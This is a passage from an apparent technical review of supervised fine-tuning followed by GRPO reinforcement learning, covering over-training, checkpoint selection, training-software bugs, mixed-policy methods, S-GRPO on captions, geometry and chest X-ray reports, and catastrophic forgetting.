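| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the best score before GRPO did worst afterwards in all three repetitions. It is hard to say how much worse, because the gap between the first and last rows is 32.5 points in the third column but only 4.4 in the fifth, and the model with 5.8 epochs unexpectedly scored higher after training than its best score during training. In the larger sample, GRPO also lowered pass@10 from every starting point.

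Aphale and Liu's explanation is that the over-trained model writes near-identical programs, so its groups stop giving a signal. I doubt that this is the full explanation. At a success rate of 18.7%, about 81% of groups of eight would be mixed if the problems were equally hard, yet in one run the model's success rate fell to 2.0% by step 200. The shortage of mixed groups can explain why it did not recover, but something else must have caused the fall. The result of their attempted repair also suggests another cause. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave some probability on every token, raised first-attempt success to 60%, at which 98% of groups would be mixed under the same assumption. That run still did worst of all, with a best pass@10 of 21.4%. The optimiser may be part of the cause, since they used LoRA at rank 128, as in Kazakov and Javat's failed run on hard mathematics.

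The same treatment did not harm a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. It started GRPO at 35% to 41% and finished with a pass@10 between 84% and 88% from every checkpoint.

In a more extreme test, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, compared 2 epochs of SFT with 32 on a 4-billion-parameter model. The entropy of its next-token predictions was 0.184 after 2 epochs and 0.024 after 32. The average scores on mathematics and general-knowledge tests were:

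| Starting point | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| 32 epochs | 10.0% | 14.9% |
| 32 epochs, then repaired | 5.4% | 17.5% |

The repair moves every weight halfway back to its value in the untrained model, then fully resets the few neurons that contribute most to the overconfident predictions. The first step alone brought the final score to 17.0%, so averaging the two sets of weights can probably recover most of the score lost to over-training. Even without the repair, the model could still learn after 32 epochs of fine-tuning. On a customer-service benchmark with a larger model, over-training lowered the final score on retail tasks from 78.3% to 70.3% but raised it on airline tasks from 16.1% to 19.9%.

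Other papers that find a middle range include *From SFT to RL* (2026), on finding security flaws in code; *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026), on generating code skeletons; and *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), on a 30-billion-parameter model that calls external tools as it reasons.

| Task | Too few epochs | Worked best | Too many epochs |
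|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, 3B model | not tested | 1 to 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Mathematics, 4B model | not tested | 2 | 32 |
| Finding security flaws | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Code skeletons | 4 to 6 | 8 to 10 | 12 to 14 |
| Reasoning with tools, 30B model | 1 | 8 | 16 |

Five epochs is too many in one row and too few in another, so it is better to save checkpoints and sample from them than to copy someone else's epoch count. An epoch on a small dataset is also far less training than an epoch on a large one.

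The reasons for failure differ too. The tool-using model's epoch-16 checkpoint solved more problems than its epoch-8 checkpoint, but its reinforcement learning run collapsed. The difference between the token probabilities computed by the trainer and by the text generator was about five times as large as in the epoch-8 run, which corrupts the ratio $\rho$ that GRPO relies on. A check for all-fail groups would not have caught this. *SignalReasoner* (2026), on mathematics for wireless signals, reports a simpler case, in which the final SFT checkpoint led to noticeably worse results than an earlier one.

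### Whether SFT scores predict the final result

Teams often pick the SFT checkpoint with the best test score. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this rule on hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU-hours and seven mathematics tests. They compared the SFT test score with two other predictors, pass@64 and the SFT loss on held-out examples. The table gives each predictor's rank correlation with the score after GRPO, where 1 means the predictor puts the models in exactly the right order.

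| What varied in SFT | Model | First-attempt score | Pass@64 | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs and amount of data | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Epochs and amount of data | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of dataset | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.94 | – |
| Choice of dataset | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | 0.98 | – |

The first-attempt score is a fair predictor, but held-out loss and pass@64 are much better. Held-out loss isn't comparable across datasets, since each has its own held-out examples. Pass@64 makes sense as a predictor because it counts the prompts on which GRPO has a realistic chance of finding something to reinforce. It misses some problems, though. In Aphale and Liu's Qwen runs, it stayed between 90% and 93% for all five checkpoints, even though their results after GRPO differed.

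Kang and colleagues also found that training on the shortest demonstrations raised the SFT score quickly but led to a lower final score than training on a random selection. For a fixed amount of SFT, two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them. With Qwen3-4B, SFT substantially raised the score before GRPO, but the final score stayed the same or fell.

*PriFT* (2026) reports a similar reversal when comparing two training losses. DFT, a variant of SFT that gives more weight to tokens the model already finds likely, produced a better checkpoint than plain SFT, but that checkpoint then improved less under reinforcement learning.

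The most surprising result comes from Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K solutions into which they had inserted errors, in 361 combinations of error type, position and frequency, and then ran GRPO on the correct problems. They also tried eight tiny examples that had the right layout and wrong arithmetic, such as one giving 26 as the sum of 655 and 115. The scores are the chance of a correct answer in two attempts:

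| SFT data | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Solutions that all contain errors (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight layout examples with wrong sums | not reported here | 69.3% |

Across all the combinations, the correlation between the score after SFT and the score after GRPO was close to zero. This is weak evidence against Kang and colleagues because the final scores barely differed, with the worst of the corrupted starting points finishing only 1.8 points below the correct one. The experiment shows that GRPO can undo bad reasoning when the model already has the skill. The untrained model answered 22% of the problems correctly at the first attempt, so if the problems were equally hard, about 86% of groups of eight attempts would have contained at least one correct answer.

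This would not carry over to a task the model cannot do at all. Eight X-ray sentences with random findings could teach a model the style of a report, but it would still be guessing the finding. Its success rate would be about chance, which may still be too low for GRPO.

### What recent model reports do

Reports on complete models treat SFT as the normal first stage. *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open training recipe, describes three epochs of SFT that took about 13 days on 64 machines, the largest single use of computing time that its developers could account for. Reinforcement learning followed, with 16 rollouts per prompt for reasoning and, at first, 64 for programming. By the formula above, groups of 64 lower the threshold success rate to about 1.1%.

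*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026) uses SFT to teach the answer format, tool-call syntax and the habit of answering in the script of the user's language. GRPO then samples 16 answers per prompt and resamples any group whose rewards are all equal. The paper warns that a habit learned in SFT can disappear quickly during reinforcement learning if no reward depends on it, even while test scores rise. An X-ray model might learn from SFT to mention the size of an effusion, then stop mentioning it during reinforcement learning if the verifier never checks for size.

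Kang and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 4 report for the opposite concern, that too much SFT can constrain the reinforcement learning that follows.

### What reinforcement learning adds after good SFT

Papers usually report the gain from the whole pipeline, which hides how much each stage contributed. Sagtani and Garg (2026) separated the contributions of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Their tasks give the model a faulty configuration and log excerpts from a GPU training job. The model must name the fault, compute quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A program checks each part and gives partial credit.

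They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on up to 1,200 tasks with perfect answers from the program that generated them. The average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Training | 200 hard tasks | 241 tasks with unfamiliar wording and variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO from the base model, 60 steps | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT, 2 epochs | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO, 60 steps | 0.830 | 0.858 |

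Nearly all of the improvement came from SFT. Before the full run, Sagtani and Garg chose their main comparison, which was the gain from GRPO after SFT on tasks with interacting faults or computed quantities. This gain was 0.22 points out of 100 on the hard set (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the unfamiliar set (0.02 to 0.68). The second gain is statistically detectable but too small to matter in practice. The intervals reflect only the choice of tasks, and a second training run could easily differ by more.

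Their explanation is similar to the one for all-fail groups. After SFT, the model's remaining errors were mostly consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks it had not fully solved, all three test answers received the same score. If every rollout misses the same part of a task, they all earn the same partial credit, so the advantages are zero even though the rewards are not.

The GRPO run from the base model is weak evidence about cold starts with a strict verifier. The base model was already earning about 0.31 in partial credit, so all-zero rewards can't explain the slow progress. The run was also short. Its 60 steps of 16 prompts covered 960 prompts, less than one pass through the training tasks, and Sagtani and Garg call its learning rate conservative. They tested a single small model, and perfect demonstrations favour SFT. The study, which cost $8.69 in computing, does establish that gains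 from the demonstrations can be mistaken for gains from reinforcement learning when the comparison is with the base model.

### Two stages against mixed-policy methods

LUFFY and similar methods are meant to outperform the two-stage pipeline by using demonstrations and rollouts together. In April 2026, Limozin, Durech and colleagues found that much of the evidence for this came from comparisons with a faulty baseline, because widely used SFT software had two bugs (*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*).

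The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. When a batch does not fit in memory, the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the weights. If the user had moved the optimiser to main memory to save space on the GPU, the optimiser received only the first micro-batch's gradient. Training therefore ignored most of each batch without raising an error. The bug dated from September 2024 and affected several programs built on DeepSpeed.

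The other bug was in how the loss was averaged. If one mini-batch has 100 answer tokens and another has 900, the correct loss is the average over all 1,000. OpenRLHF, the program used for LUFFY's baseline, averaged each mini-batch separately and then averaged the two results, so each token in the smaller mini-batch counted nine times as much as one in the larger.

On six tests, SFT with both bugs averaged 48.3%. Fixing only the averaging bug raised this to 49.1%, fixing only the DeepSpeed optimiser bug raised it to 53.4%, and fixing both raised it to 54.0%. SFT in a separate program without either bug reached 53.8%. LUFFY and ReLIFT ran on software without the DeepSpeed bug, so that bug lowered only the SFT baseline's scores.

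Limozin and colleagues then compared the corrected pipeline with five mixed-policy methods. LUFFY puts a demonstration in every group. ReLIFT alternates between reinforcement learning and SFT on problems the model fails. SRFT adds the two losses in every batch, with weights that depend on entropy. Prefix-RFT has the model continue the opening of a demonstration. HPT uses SFT when every rollout fails and GRPO otherwise, which makes it the closest to S-GRPO. All used the same set of about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and trained for 500 steps.

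| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2% | 52.4% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 57.0% | 59.9% | 43.7% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% | 14.4% |
| ReLIFT | 48.8% | 56.2% | 15.6% |
| SRFT | 53.2% | 62.5% | 16.2% |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8% | 58.4% | 17.0% |
| HPT | 52.7% | 59.0% | 21.5% |

The two ReLIFT figures for Qwen and the LUFFY and ReLIFT figures for Llama come from single reruns by Limozin and colleagues. The other mixed-policy scores are the published ones. Their rerun of LUFFY on Qwen scored 46.3% in mathematics, nearly four points below the published figure, so the reruns may somewhat understate how well these methods perform. The two-stage pipeline also beats every published mathematics average in the table.

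SRFT's published advantage had a different cause, which was that its SFT baseline used a learning rate ten times lower than the others. On six tests, SFT scored 48.3% when Limozin and colleagues used those settings and 53.8% when they used their own, which cuts SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

The Llama results matter most for cold starts, because Llama was trained on much less mathematics than Qwen. After SFT, Llama began reinforcement learning with a training reward of about 60%. LUFFY's reward started near zero and stayed almost flat for 500 steps, and ReLIFT's never exceeded 30%. In LUFFY's original tests, the reward on Llama rose steadily while plain reinforcement learning stalled, so the method can help, but much less than a proper round of SFT. This fits the earlier calculation that LUFFY gives a very unlikely token about a hundredth of the weight that SFT does. HPT, which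 applies the full SFT loss to failed problems, did best of the five on Llama. The comparison among the five is rough because three of the scores come from papers that used a simpler prompt.

The pipeline can also use less compute. With only 50 steps of GRPO, at a higher learning rate, it scored 55.6% in mathematics and 59.2% in other subjects on Qwen. Limozin and colleagues estimate that training this version took $3.63 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $6.65 \times 10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.76 \times 10^{19}$ for ReLIFT. These estimates do not cover the 500-step version that scored 57.0%, which probably took more compute than LUFFY because it had as many reinforcement learning steps plus SFT.

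Other comparisons in which SFT does badly are worth checking for the DeepSpeed bug. In the GCPO results described earlier, for example, SFT left the smaller model almost ten points worse than no training, though there is no evidence that those runs used the faulty software. One sign of the bug is an unusually small gradient norm, which a short comparison run in a second training program would reveal.

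### The case for mixing

SRFT scored 62.5% outside mathematics, ahead of the pipeline's 59.9%. SFT alone seems to have hurt performance there. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question, the SFT model scored 24.6%, about the same as guessing. GRPO then raised the score to 40.6%, still below SRFT's 46.4%.

Limozin and colleagues trained only on mathematics, with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They could not confirm which SFT settings the ReLIFT and HPT teams had used. They also did not try a mixed-policy method on a model already trained with sound SFT, which they acknowledge might bring further gains. That combination would suit S-GRPO's conditional rule, because only the hardest prompts would still need an injected answer after SFT.

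Later work has so far supported the main finding but has not settled these points. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that a carefully run two-stage pipeline remains a strong baseline. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) reports that, with only 128 demonstrations instead of 46,000, HPT worked better when it always used SFT on the demonstrated problems than when it switched between SFT and reinforcement learning.

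The strongest result for mixing comes from *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which tested a method that runs one batch of SFT and one of reinforcement learning from the same weights at every step. The model solved more mathematics problems when it had many attempts, but its success rate at the first attempt was lower than with either SFT or reinforcement learning alone. It kept its general abilities about as well as with reinforcement learning alone, while every recipe with a separate SFT stage lost 5 to 8 percentage points on tests outside mathematics.

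## What the tests on captions, geometry answers and X-ray reports show

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics, where the verifier checks only a final answer. In April 2026, Yan and colleagues tested S-GRPO, which injects the reference answer when every rollout fails, on tasks where it judges the whole text. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads both images and text, and trained it separately on three datasets:

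- COCO Caption has 123,287 everyday photographs with captions written by people.
- Geo170K has questions about geometry diagrams. They used the part with direct answers and no written reasoning, with 57,252 examples for training and 3,000 for testing.
- OpenI, the chest X-ray collection introduced earlier, has 5,423 images for training and 1,000 for testing.

The judge was the small language model described earlier, with its pass mark of 0.9, and each group had five rollouts.

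### What the scores measure

Four scores compare the model's text with the reference text. BLEU-1 is the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for very short outputs. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. CIDEr compares runs of one to four words and gives more weight to runs that are rare in the dataset, so "pleural effusion" counts for more than "there is". CIDEr scores can exceed 1. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations extracted from each text, so it depends less on phrasing.

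Three other tests measure forgetting. MMMU has college-level questions about images. MME has yes-or-no questions about images. Its maximum score is 2,800, and random guessing earns about 1,050. IFEval tests whether the model follows text instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The IFEval figures below are the share of individual instructions the model followed.

### Where plain GRPO stalled

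The table shows CIDEr scores. In "GRPO with reasoning", the model generates reasoning before its answer, while in "GRPO, direct answer" it generates only the answer. "SFT with KL penalty" adds a penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to those of the untrained model. RCPA is the earlier method that shows the model part of the reference answer and gradually withdraws it.

| Training | Captions | Geometry | X-ray reports |
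|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 0.274 | 0.0002 |
| Full SFT | 1.017 | 2.311 | 0.0903 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 0.765 | 1.883 | 0.0813 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 0.270 | 0.266 | 0.0003 |
| GRPO, direct answer | 0.319 | 0.354 | 0.0003 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.992 | 2.290 | 0.0896 |
| RCPA | 0.981 | 2.282 | 0.0886 |
| Injection in every group | 1.018 | 2.309 | 0.0901 |
| Injection in all-fail groups only (S-GRPO) | 1.011 | 2.301 | 0.0899 |

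On X-ray reports, GRPO barely changed the scores, with or without reasoning, as the theory predicts for a stall. BLEU-1 went from 0.116 to 0.118. DAPO, which replaces groups that give no signal, did no better.

The result on captions is harder to explain. Yan and colleagues say that GRPO stalled completely there, citing its BLEU-1 score of 0.225, but the untrained model scored 0.446. A stalled run barely changes the weights, so it should barely change the score, yet the score fell by about half. ROUGE-L and SPICE also fell, while CIDEr rose slightly.

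The version without reasoning kept BLEU-1 at 0.444 and raised CIDEr to 0.319, so the reasoning step probably caused the fall. For example, if some of the reasoning ended up in the scored text, it would add many words that aren't in a short caption. This can't be the full explanation, because GRPO with reasoning showed no similar fall on geometry or X-rays. The rise in CIDEr also suggests that the version without reasoning learned something, though it closed only 12% of the gap to full SFT.

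The paper gives no success rate for the untrained model on any of the three tasks, so it is also unclear how cold the start was on captions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B can already describe a photograph well. Full SFT multiplied its CIDEr score by 4.5 but its SPICE score, which depends less on wording, by only 1.3, so much of what the model lacked was probably the short, plain style of COCO captions. An instruction to write one sentence of about ten words might have produced more passes before any training.

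### Similar task scores, very different forgetting

Several methods ended with similar results on the tasks, but they differed far more in how much the model forgot. Each cell gives MME, then IFEval.

| Training | Captions | Geometry | X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,333 / 70.4% | 2,333 / 70.4% | 2,333 / 70.4% |
| Full SFT | 735 / 34.1% | 2,172 / 64.5% | 1,623 / 63.7% |
| SFT with KL penalty | 1,934 / 64.2% | 2,200 / 66.8% | 2,100 / 67.2% |
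| GRPO with reasoning | 2,302 / 74.1% | 2,346 / 71.3% | 2,356 / 70.6% |
| GRPO, direct answer | 2,316 / 72.4% | 2,321 / 70.6% | 2,315 / 71.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 901 / 41.2% | 2,199 / 65.9% | 1,711 / 65.0% |
| RCPA | 2,289 / 73.3% | 2,315 / 72.8% | 2,321 / 70.6% |
| Injection in every group | 2,210 / 71.8% | 2,222 / 71.0% | 2,302 / 70.0% |
| Injection in all-fail groups only (S-GRPO) | 2,301 / 73.9% | 2,322 / 72.9% | 2,345 / 71.0% |

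On captions, the two-stage pipeline and S-GRPO nearly tied on CIDEr, at 0.992 and 1.011, but their MME scores were 901 and 2,301. The MME gap was smaller on X-ray reports (1,711 against 2,345) and much smaller on geometry (2,199 against 2,322). If these figures hold up, the main argument for S-GRPO is that it causes less forgetting, because its advantage on the tasks is tiny.

The two lowest MME scores, 735 and 901, are below the 1,050 that a model would get by guessing. A model that had forgotten how to interpret images should still get about half the yes-or-no questions right. More likely, the model stopped answering yes or no, perhaps because it had learned to respond to every image with a caption. That would also explain the collapse on IFEval, since a ten-word caption breaks most instructions about length and format. MMMU fell much less, from 51.2% to 42.4%.

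Such a model is still useless as a general assistant, but the damage may be easier to repair than a loss of knowledge. Mixing a few general instructions into the SFT data might be enough. Reading a few dozen of the model's MME answers would show which kind of damage occurred, but Yan and colleagues don't publish any.

GRPO repaired only a little of the damage from SFT, raising MME from 735 to 901 on captions and from 1,623 to 1,711 on X-rays. One reason may be the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the untrained model in S-GRPO but usually keeps it close to the SFT checkpoint in a two-stage pipeline. That checkpoint has already forgotten a great deal. The paper doesn't say which reference the two-stage run used. A simple test of this explanation would be to use the untrained model as the reference in the second stage.

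In the RCPA paper, Yan and colleagues also tried a much shorter SFT stage, using only a tenth of an epoch before GRPO:

| Training | Captions: CIDEr / MME | Geometry: CIDEr / MME | X-ray reports: CIDEr / MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, direct answer | 0.319 / 2,316 | 0.354 / 2,321 | 0.0003 / 2,315 |
| 0.1 epoch of SFT, then GRPO | 0.678 / 1,976 | 1.689 / 2,220 | 0.0823 / 1,989 |
| 1 epoch of SFT, then GRPO | 0.992 / 901 | 2.290 / 2,199 | 0.0896 / 1,711 |

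On X-rays, a tenth of an epoch of SFT, only about 540 images, was enough to end the stall and reach 92% of the CIDEr score that a full epoch gave. It also lowered the MME score by 344 points. Yan and colleagues conclude that even a little SFT does lasting harm. But so much forgetting from so few examples could equally mean that the learning rate was too high, and neither paper reports the learning rate.

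### What happens as the threshold rises

In the caption tests, Yan and colleagues also varied the similarity score needed to pass. With a higher threshold, every attempt fails in more groups, so the trainer injects the reference more often.

| Threshold | CIDEr | MME | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.226 | 2,333 | 70.4% |
| 0 | 0.242 | 2,352 | 74.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.549 | 2,331 | 74.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.818 | 2,314 | 74.0% |
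| 0.9 | 1.011 | 2,301 | 73.9% |
| 1 | 1.017 | 2,226 | 68.9% |
| Full SFT | 1.017 | 735 | 34.1% |

At threshold 0, every output passes, so no group gives a signal and the trainer never injects anything. This run should have finished with the same scores as the untrained model, but it scored 3.8 points higher on IFEval and 18 points higher on MME.

Those differences presumably come from the evaluation, or from some part of the training that the paper doesn't describe. Either way, they show roughly how large a difference must be to be meaningful. S-GRPO's 3.5-point gain over the untrained model on IFEval is no larger than the gain from training with no signal. The collapse under full SFT is far too large to dismiss in this way.

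From there, CIDEr rises steadily with the threshold. At a threshold of 1, where only a perfect score from the judge passes, CIDEr matches full SFT to three decimal places. It also closely matches the version that injects the reference into every group, as expected if almost every group fails.

The experiment changes two things, since a higher threshold also makes the reward stricter for the model's own successes. Running plain GRPO at 0.3 and 0.6 would separate the effects. At these lower thresholds, many more groups should have mixed rewards, so GRPO might learn a good deal without any injection. Yan and colleagues report no such runs, and they give no figures for how often injection happened at any threshold or stage of training. They say injection faded out as the model improved, but the results at 0.9 are so close to those of SFT that it may have continued for much of the run.

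Errors by the judge also affect when injection happens. The earlier calculations assumed that the 6% of judgments it got wrong in all-fail groups were rejections of good texts, but the paper doesn't say which kind of error it found. If the judge was passing bad texts instead, and its errors are independent, about 27% of the groups that should trigger injection would not. In those groups, a bad text would usually get the +2 advantage meant for the reference, which would be worse than rejecting good texts because it rewards mistakes.

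A judge that rejects correct captions for differing from the reference may be a bigger problem than one that makes careless mistakes. Two people can describe the same photograph correctly but mention different things, and a judge that uses one description as its only reference will reject the other. COCO has several human captions per photograph, so this is easy to test by giving the judge one person's caption as the reference and another's as the rollout. If many of these pairs fail, much of the "cold start" on captions comes from the judge.

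### How much of the gain is imitation

Across four measures and three datasets, S-GRPO scored slightly below full SFT eleven times and tied once. On CIDEr, it achieved between 99.2% and 99.6% of full SFT's improvement over the untrained model. Since S-GRPO never scored higher than full SFT, the results suggest that its reinforcement learning added little to the imitation.

This pattern fits a model that mostly learned to imitate the references, but it doesn't prove that, because all the task scores compare the output with the reference text, which is what SFT trains the model to produce. Reinforcement learning could have made the X-ray findings more accurate without raising any of these scores. Running the judge on the test images would be the obvious way to find out, since the training is meant to raise the judge's pass rate, but Yan and colleagues show only the reward during training.

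The X-ray sentence from earlier shows how misleading word overlap can be. The reference is "Small left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax".

| Output | Correct? | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small right pleural effusion, no pneumothorax. | No | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Minor left-sided pleural fluid without pneumothorax. | Yes | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first output names the wrong lung but shares five of its six words with the reference, while the second is correct but shares only two. The geometry results have the same weakness, because an answer with the right wording and the wrong angle would score well. Yan and colleagues don't report how many geometry answers were correct.

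### A report written without the X-ray

Chest X-rays make this problem worse because so many of them are normal. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that splits each report into separate findings and counts the clinically significant errors. The paper uses this method to compare ten report-writing models with a fixed template that describes a normal chest and is the same for every patient.

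On IU-Xray, also called OpenI, the template had 0.38 significant errors per report and the best model had 0.37. Reports in this test set average only 0.65 significant findings, so a description of a healthy chest is usually close to the truth.

The template also got a ROUGE-L score of 0.264. In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, the untrained model scored 0.130, S-GRPO 0.239 and full SFT 0.240. A text that ignores the image therefore scored higher than every model in their table. The two studies used different test images and may have prepared the reports differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a model could apparently make the entire gain in ROUGE-L by learning to write a standard report of normal findings, so these scores can't show whether S-GRPO learned anything about X-rays.

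A clearer test would use a dataset with sicker patients. On MIMIC-CXR, which contains emergency and hospital cases, Corbière and colleagues found 2.53 significant errors per report for the template and 2.08 for the best model. Clinical measures were also available well before S-GRPO. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluates its reports with ROUGE-L and several clinical measures, including RadGraph F1, which checks medical entities and their relations.

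Better measures would help with training too. *Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) points out that when a report contains several abnormalities, one reward for the whole report gives little information about each. Injection doesn't solve this, because it still assigns one advantage to the whole text.

### How fair the comparison is

The S-GRPO paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, and it omits the learning rates and the number of epochs for full SFT. These omissions matter less for the very large MME gap on captions than for the near-tie on CIDEr between S-GRPO and the two-stage pipeline, where a difference of 0.019 could easily reverse with another seed. The same caution applies to the comparison between injecting in every group and injecting only in all-fail groups, where the task scores are nearly equal and the MME gap ranges from 43 to 100 points.

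A more serious problem with the baselines is that the S-GRPO and RCPA papers report identical scores, to the last digit, for the untrained model, full SFT, SFT with a KL penalty, both versions of GRPO, the two-stage pipeline and RCPA. Separate training runs would not agree so exactly, so the later paper almost certainly reused the earlier results. But the papers describe different verifiers. For RCPA, Yan and colleagues used the combined similarity score described earlier, with its lower threshold of 0.7 to 0.8, rather than the language-model judge.

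The GRPO results in the tables may therefore come from a different and possibly easier verifier than the S-GRPO results. An easier verifier would make the stall on X-rays even stronger evidence of a cold start, but the comparison may not isolate the effect of injection. The S-GRPO paper includes a learning curve in which GRPO's reward stays flat under the strict judge, but no matching table of test scores.

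The SFT baselines look weak as well. There is one full-SFT run and one with a KL penalty of unstated strength, so there is no sign that anyone tuned SFT to reduce forgetting. The LoRA version gave bizarre results. After SFT on geometry answers, its CIDEr score on geometry fell from 0.274 to 0.0009, while its MMMU score rose from 51% to 61%. SFT shouldn't make a model almost incapable of the task it has just practised and ten points better at college-level questions. Something probably went wrong in the training or the evaluation. (LlamaFactory, the SFT software, can also suffer from the two bugs that Limozin and colleagues found, though the paper doesn't say whether the affected settings were on.)

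Yan and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.9 from results on the same tests as the main comparison, and they mention no separate validation data. They apparently did not tune the two-stage pipeline's settings in a similar way.

The S-GRPO paper also doesn't measure the time or compute of either method, though it presents the separate SFT stage as expensive. SFT processes each reference once per epoch. S-GRPO has to generate five texts for every prompt and run a language model to judge each of them, so it is unlikely to take less compute than an epoch of SFT. Yan and colleagues report that each RCPA step took 56% longer than a GRPO step. They also say that the stage with prefixes took 28% of the training time, although by their formula it lasts only a sixteenth of the steps. That would make steps with a prefix about six times slower than the others, when they should be faster because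 they need less generation.

### Forgetting in other studies

Several research groups have compared forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning. The best-known explanation comes from *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal. According to the account of this work in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), the crucial difference is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs, which change as the model changes, while SFT uses fixed text from elsewhere.

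Some results fit this account well. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) trained models on a series of image tasks. On a forgetting score where 0 means no forgetting, a 3-billion-parameter model scored −4.4 after SFT, −2.8 after SFT with some of the old training data replayed, and −0.4 after GRPO. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) used the same base model as S-GRPO and trained it to read instruments such as gauges. Its MMMU score rose from 52.4% to 54.3% after GRPO. On photographs of real instruments, it scored 19.7% after GRPO and 12.5% after SFT. The model could already read 10.9% of the synthetic training instruments, though, so GRPO had successes to learn from.

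Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that such tests are too easy because their datasets are years older than the model, which may have been trained on similar data. They built a benchmark from five recent image-reasoning tasks, including medical questions and financial charts. After training on these tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, fell from 56.7% to 44.4% with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and to 27.2% with SFT.

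They also explain why GRPO's KL penalty may not prevent forgetting. The penalty compares the new and old models on prompts from the current task, while forgetting happens on other prompts. Their theorem says that if $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence per token on an old task, measured on texts from the old model, the change in the average reward on that task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

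where $B$ is the range of the reward and $H$ the maximum length of the output. With a 1/0 reward, 40 tokens and an average divergence of 0.001, the old success rate can fall by at most 14 percentage points. A penalty on caption prompts gives no such guarantee for IFEval. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, GRPO's KL penalty failed to reduce forgetting and made the model learn new tasks less well. This is a problem for Yan and colleagues, who credit the penalty with preserving S-GRPO's ability to follow instructions.

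Divergence may not be the right quantity to watch. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than SFT, even though it moved the model's outputs further from the original model's.

Joshi and colleagues pose the strongest challenge to the whole comparison. They found that the learning rate and batch size used in SFT can determine whether a model forgets a lot or hardly anything. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter text model to use software tools. Lowering both settings reduced the score on the new task by 1.0 percentage point but preserved 9.3 points on tests of older abilities. In another, they reproduced a published comparison in which SFT caused much more forgetting than GRPO. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO on the new task and lost almost nothing elsewhere.

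Careful tuning didn't always prevent forgetting. On questions from the American bar exam, the best SFT settings gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 points on older abilities, while a method that trains the model on its own outputs gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Joshi and colleagues tested only text models, so the results may not carry over to captions. But most of the loss they found was on tests where the model writes out its answer, such as IFEval, while scores on tests with fixed options stayed fairly stable. The captioning model's score also fell much more on IFEval than on MMMU.

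S-GRPO's results also count against the idea that training on outside text causes forgetting. The version that injects the reference into every group trains constantly on text the model didn't write. It matched full SFT on captions, at 1.018 CIDEr, but scored 2,210 on MME, compared with 735 for full SFT. Something other than the source of the text must have protected the model from forgetting.

One candidate explanation is the learning rate, which is usually lower in reinforcement learning than in SFT, and another is clipping. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces much of SFT's forgetting to tokens where the model confidently predicts something different from the reference. These tokens produce very large gradients, and ignoring them nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. The model also gives them low probability, and clipping restricts improbable tokens most. *Learning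 Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a small mathematical model that fitting the style of correct answers is enough to disturb earlier learning, and a caption dataset teaches a great deal of style. An SFT run with clipping and the same learning rate as S-GRPO would test both candidates.

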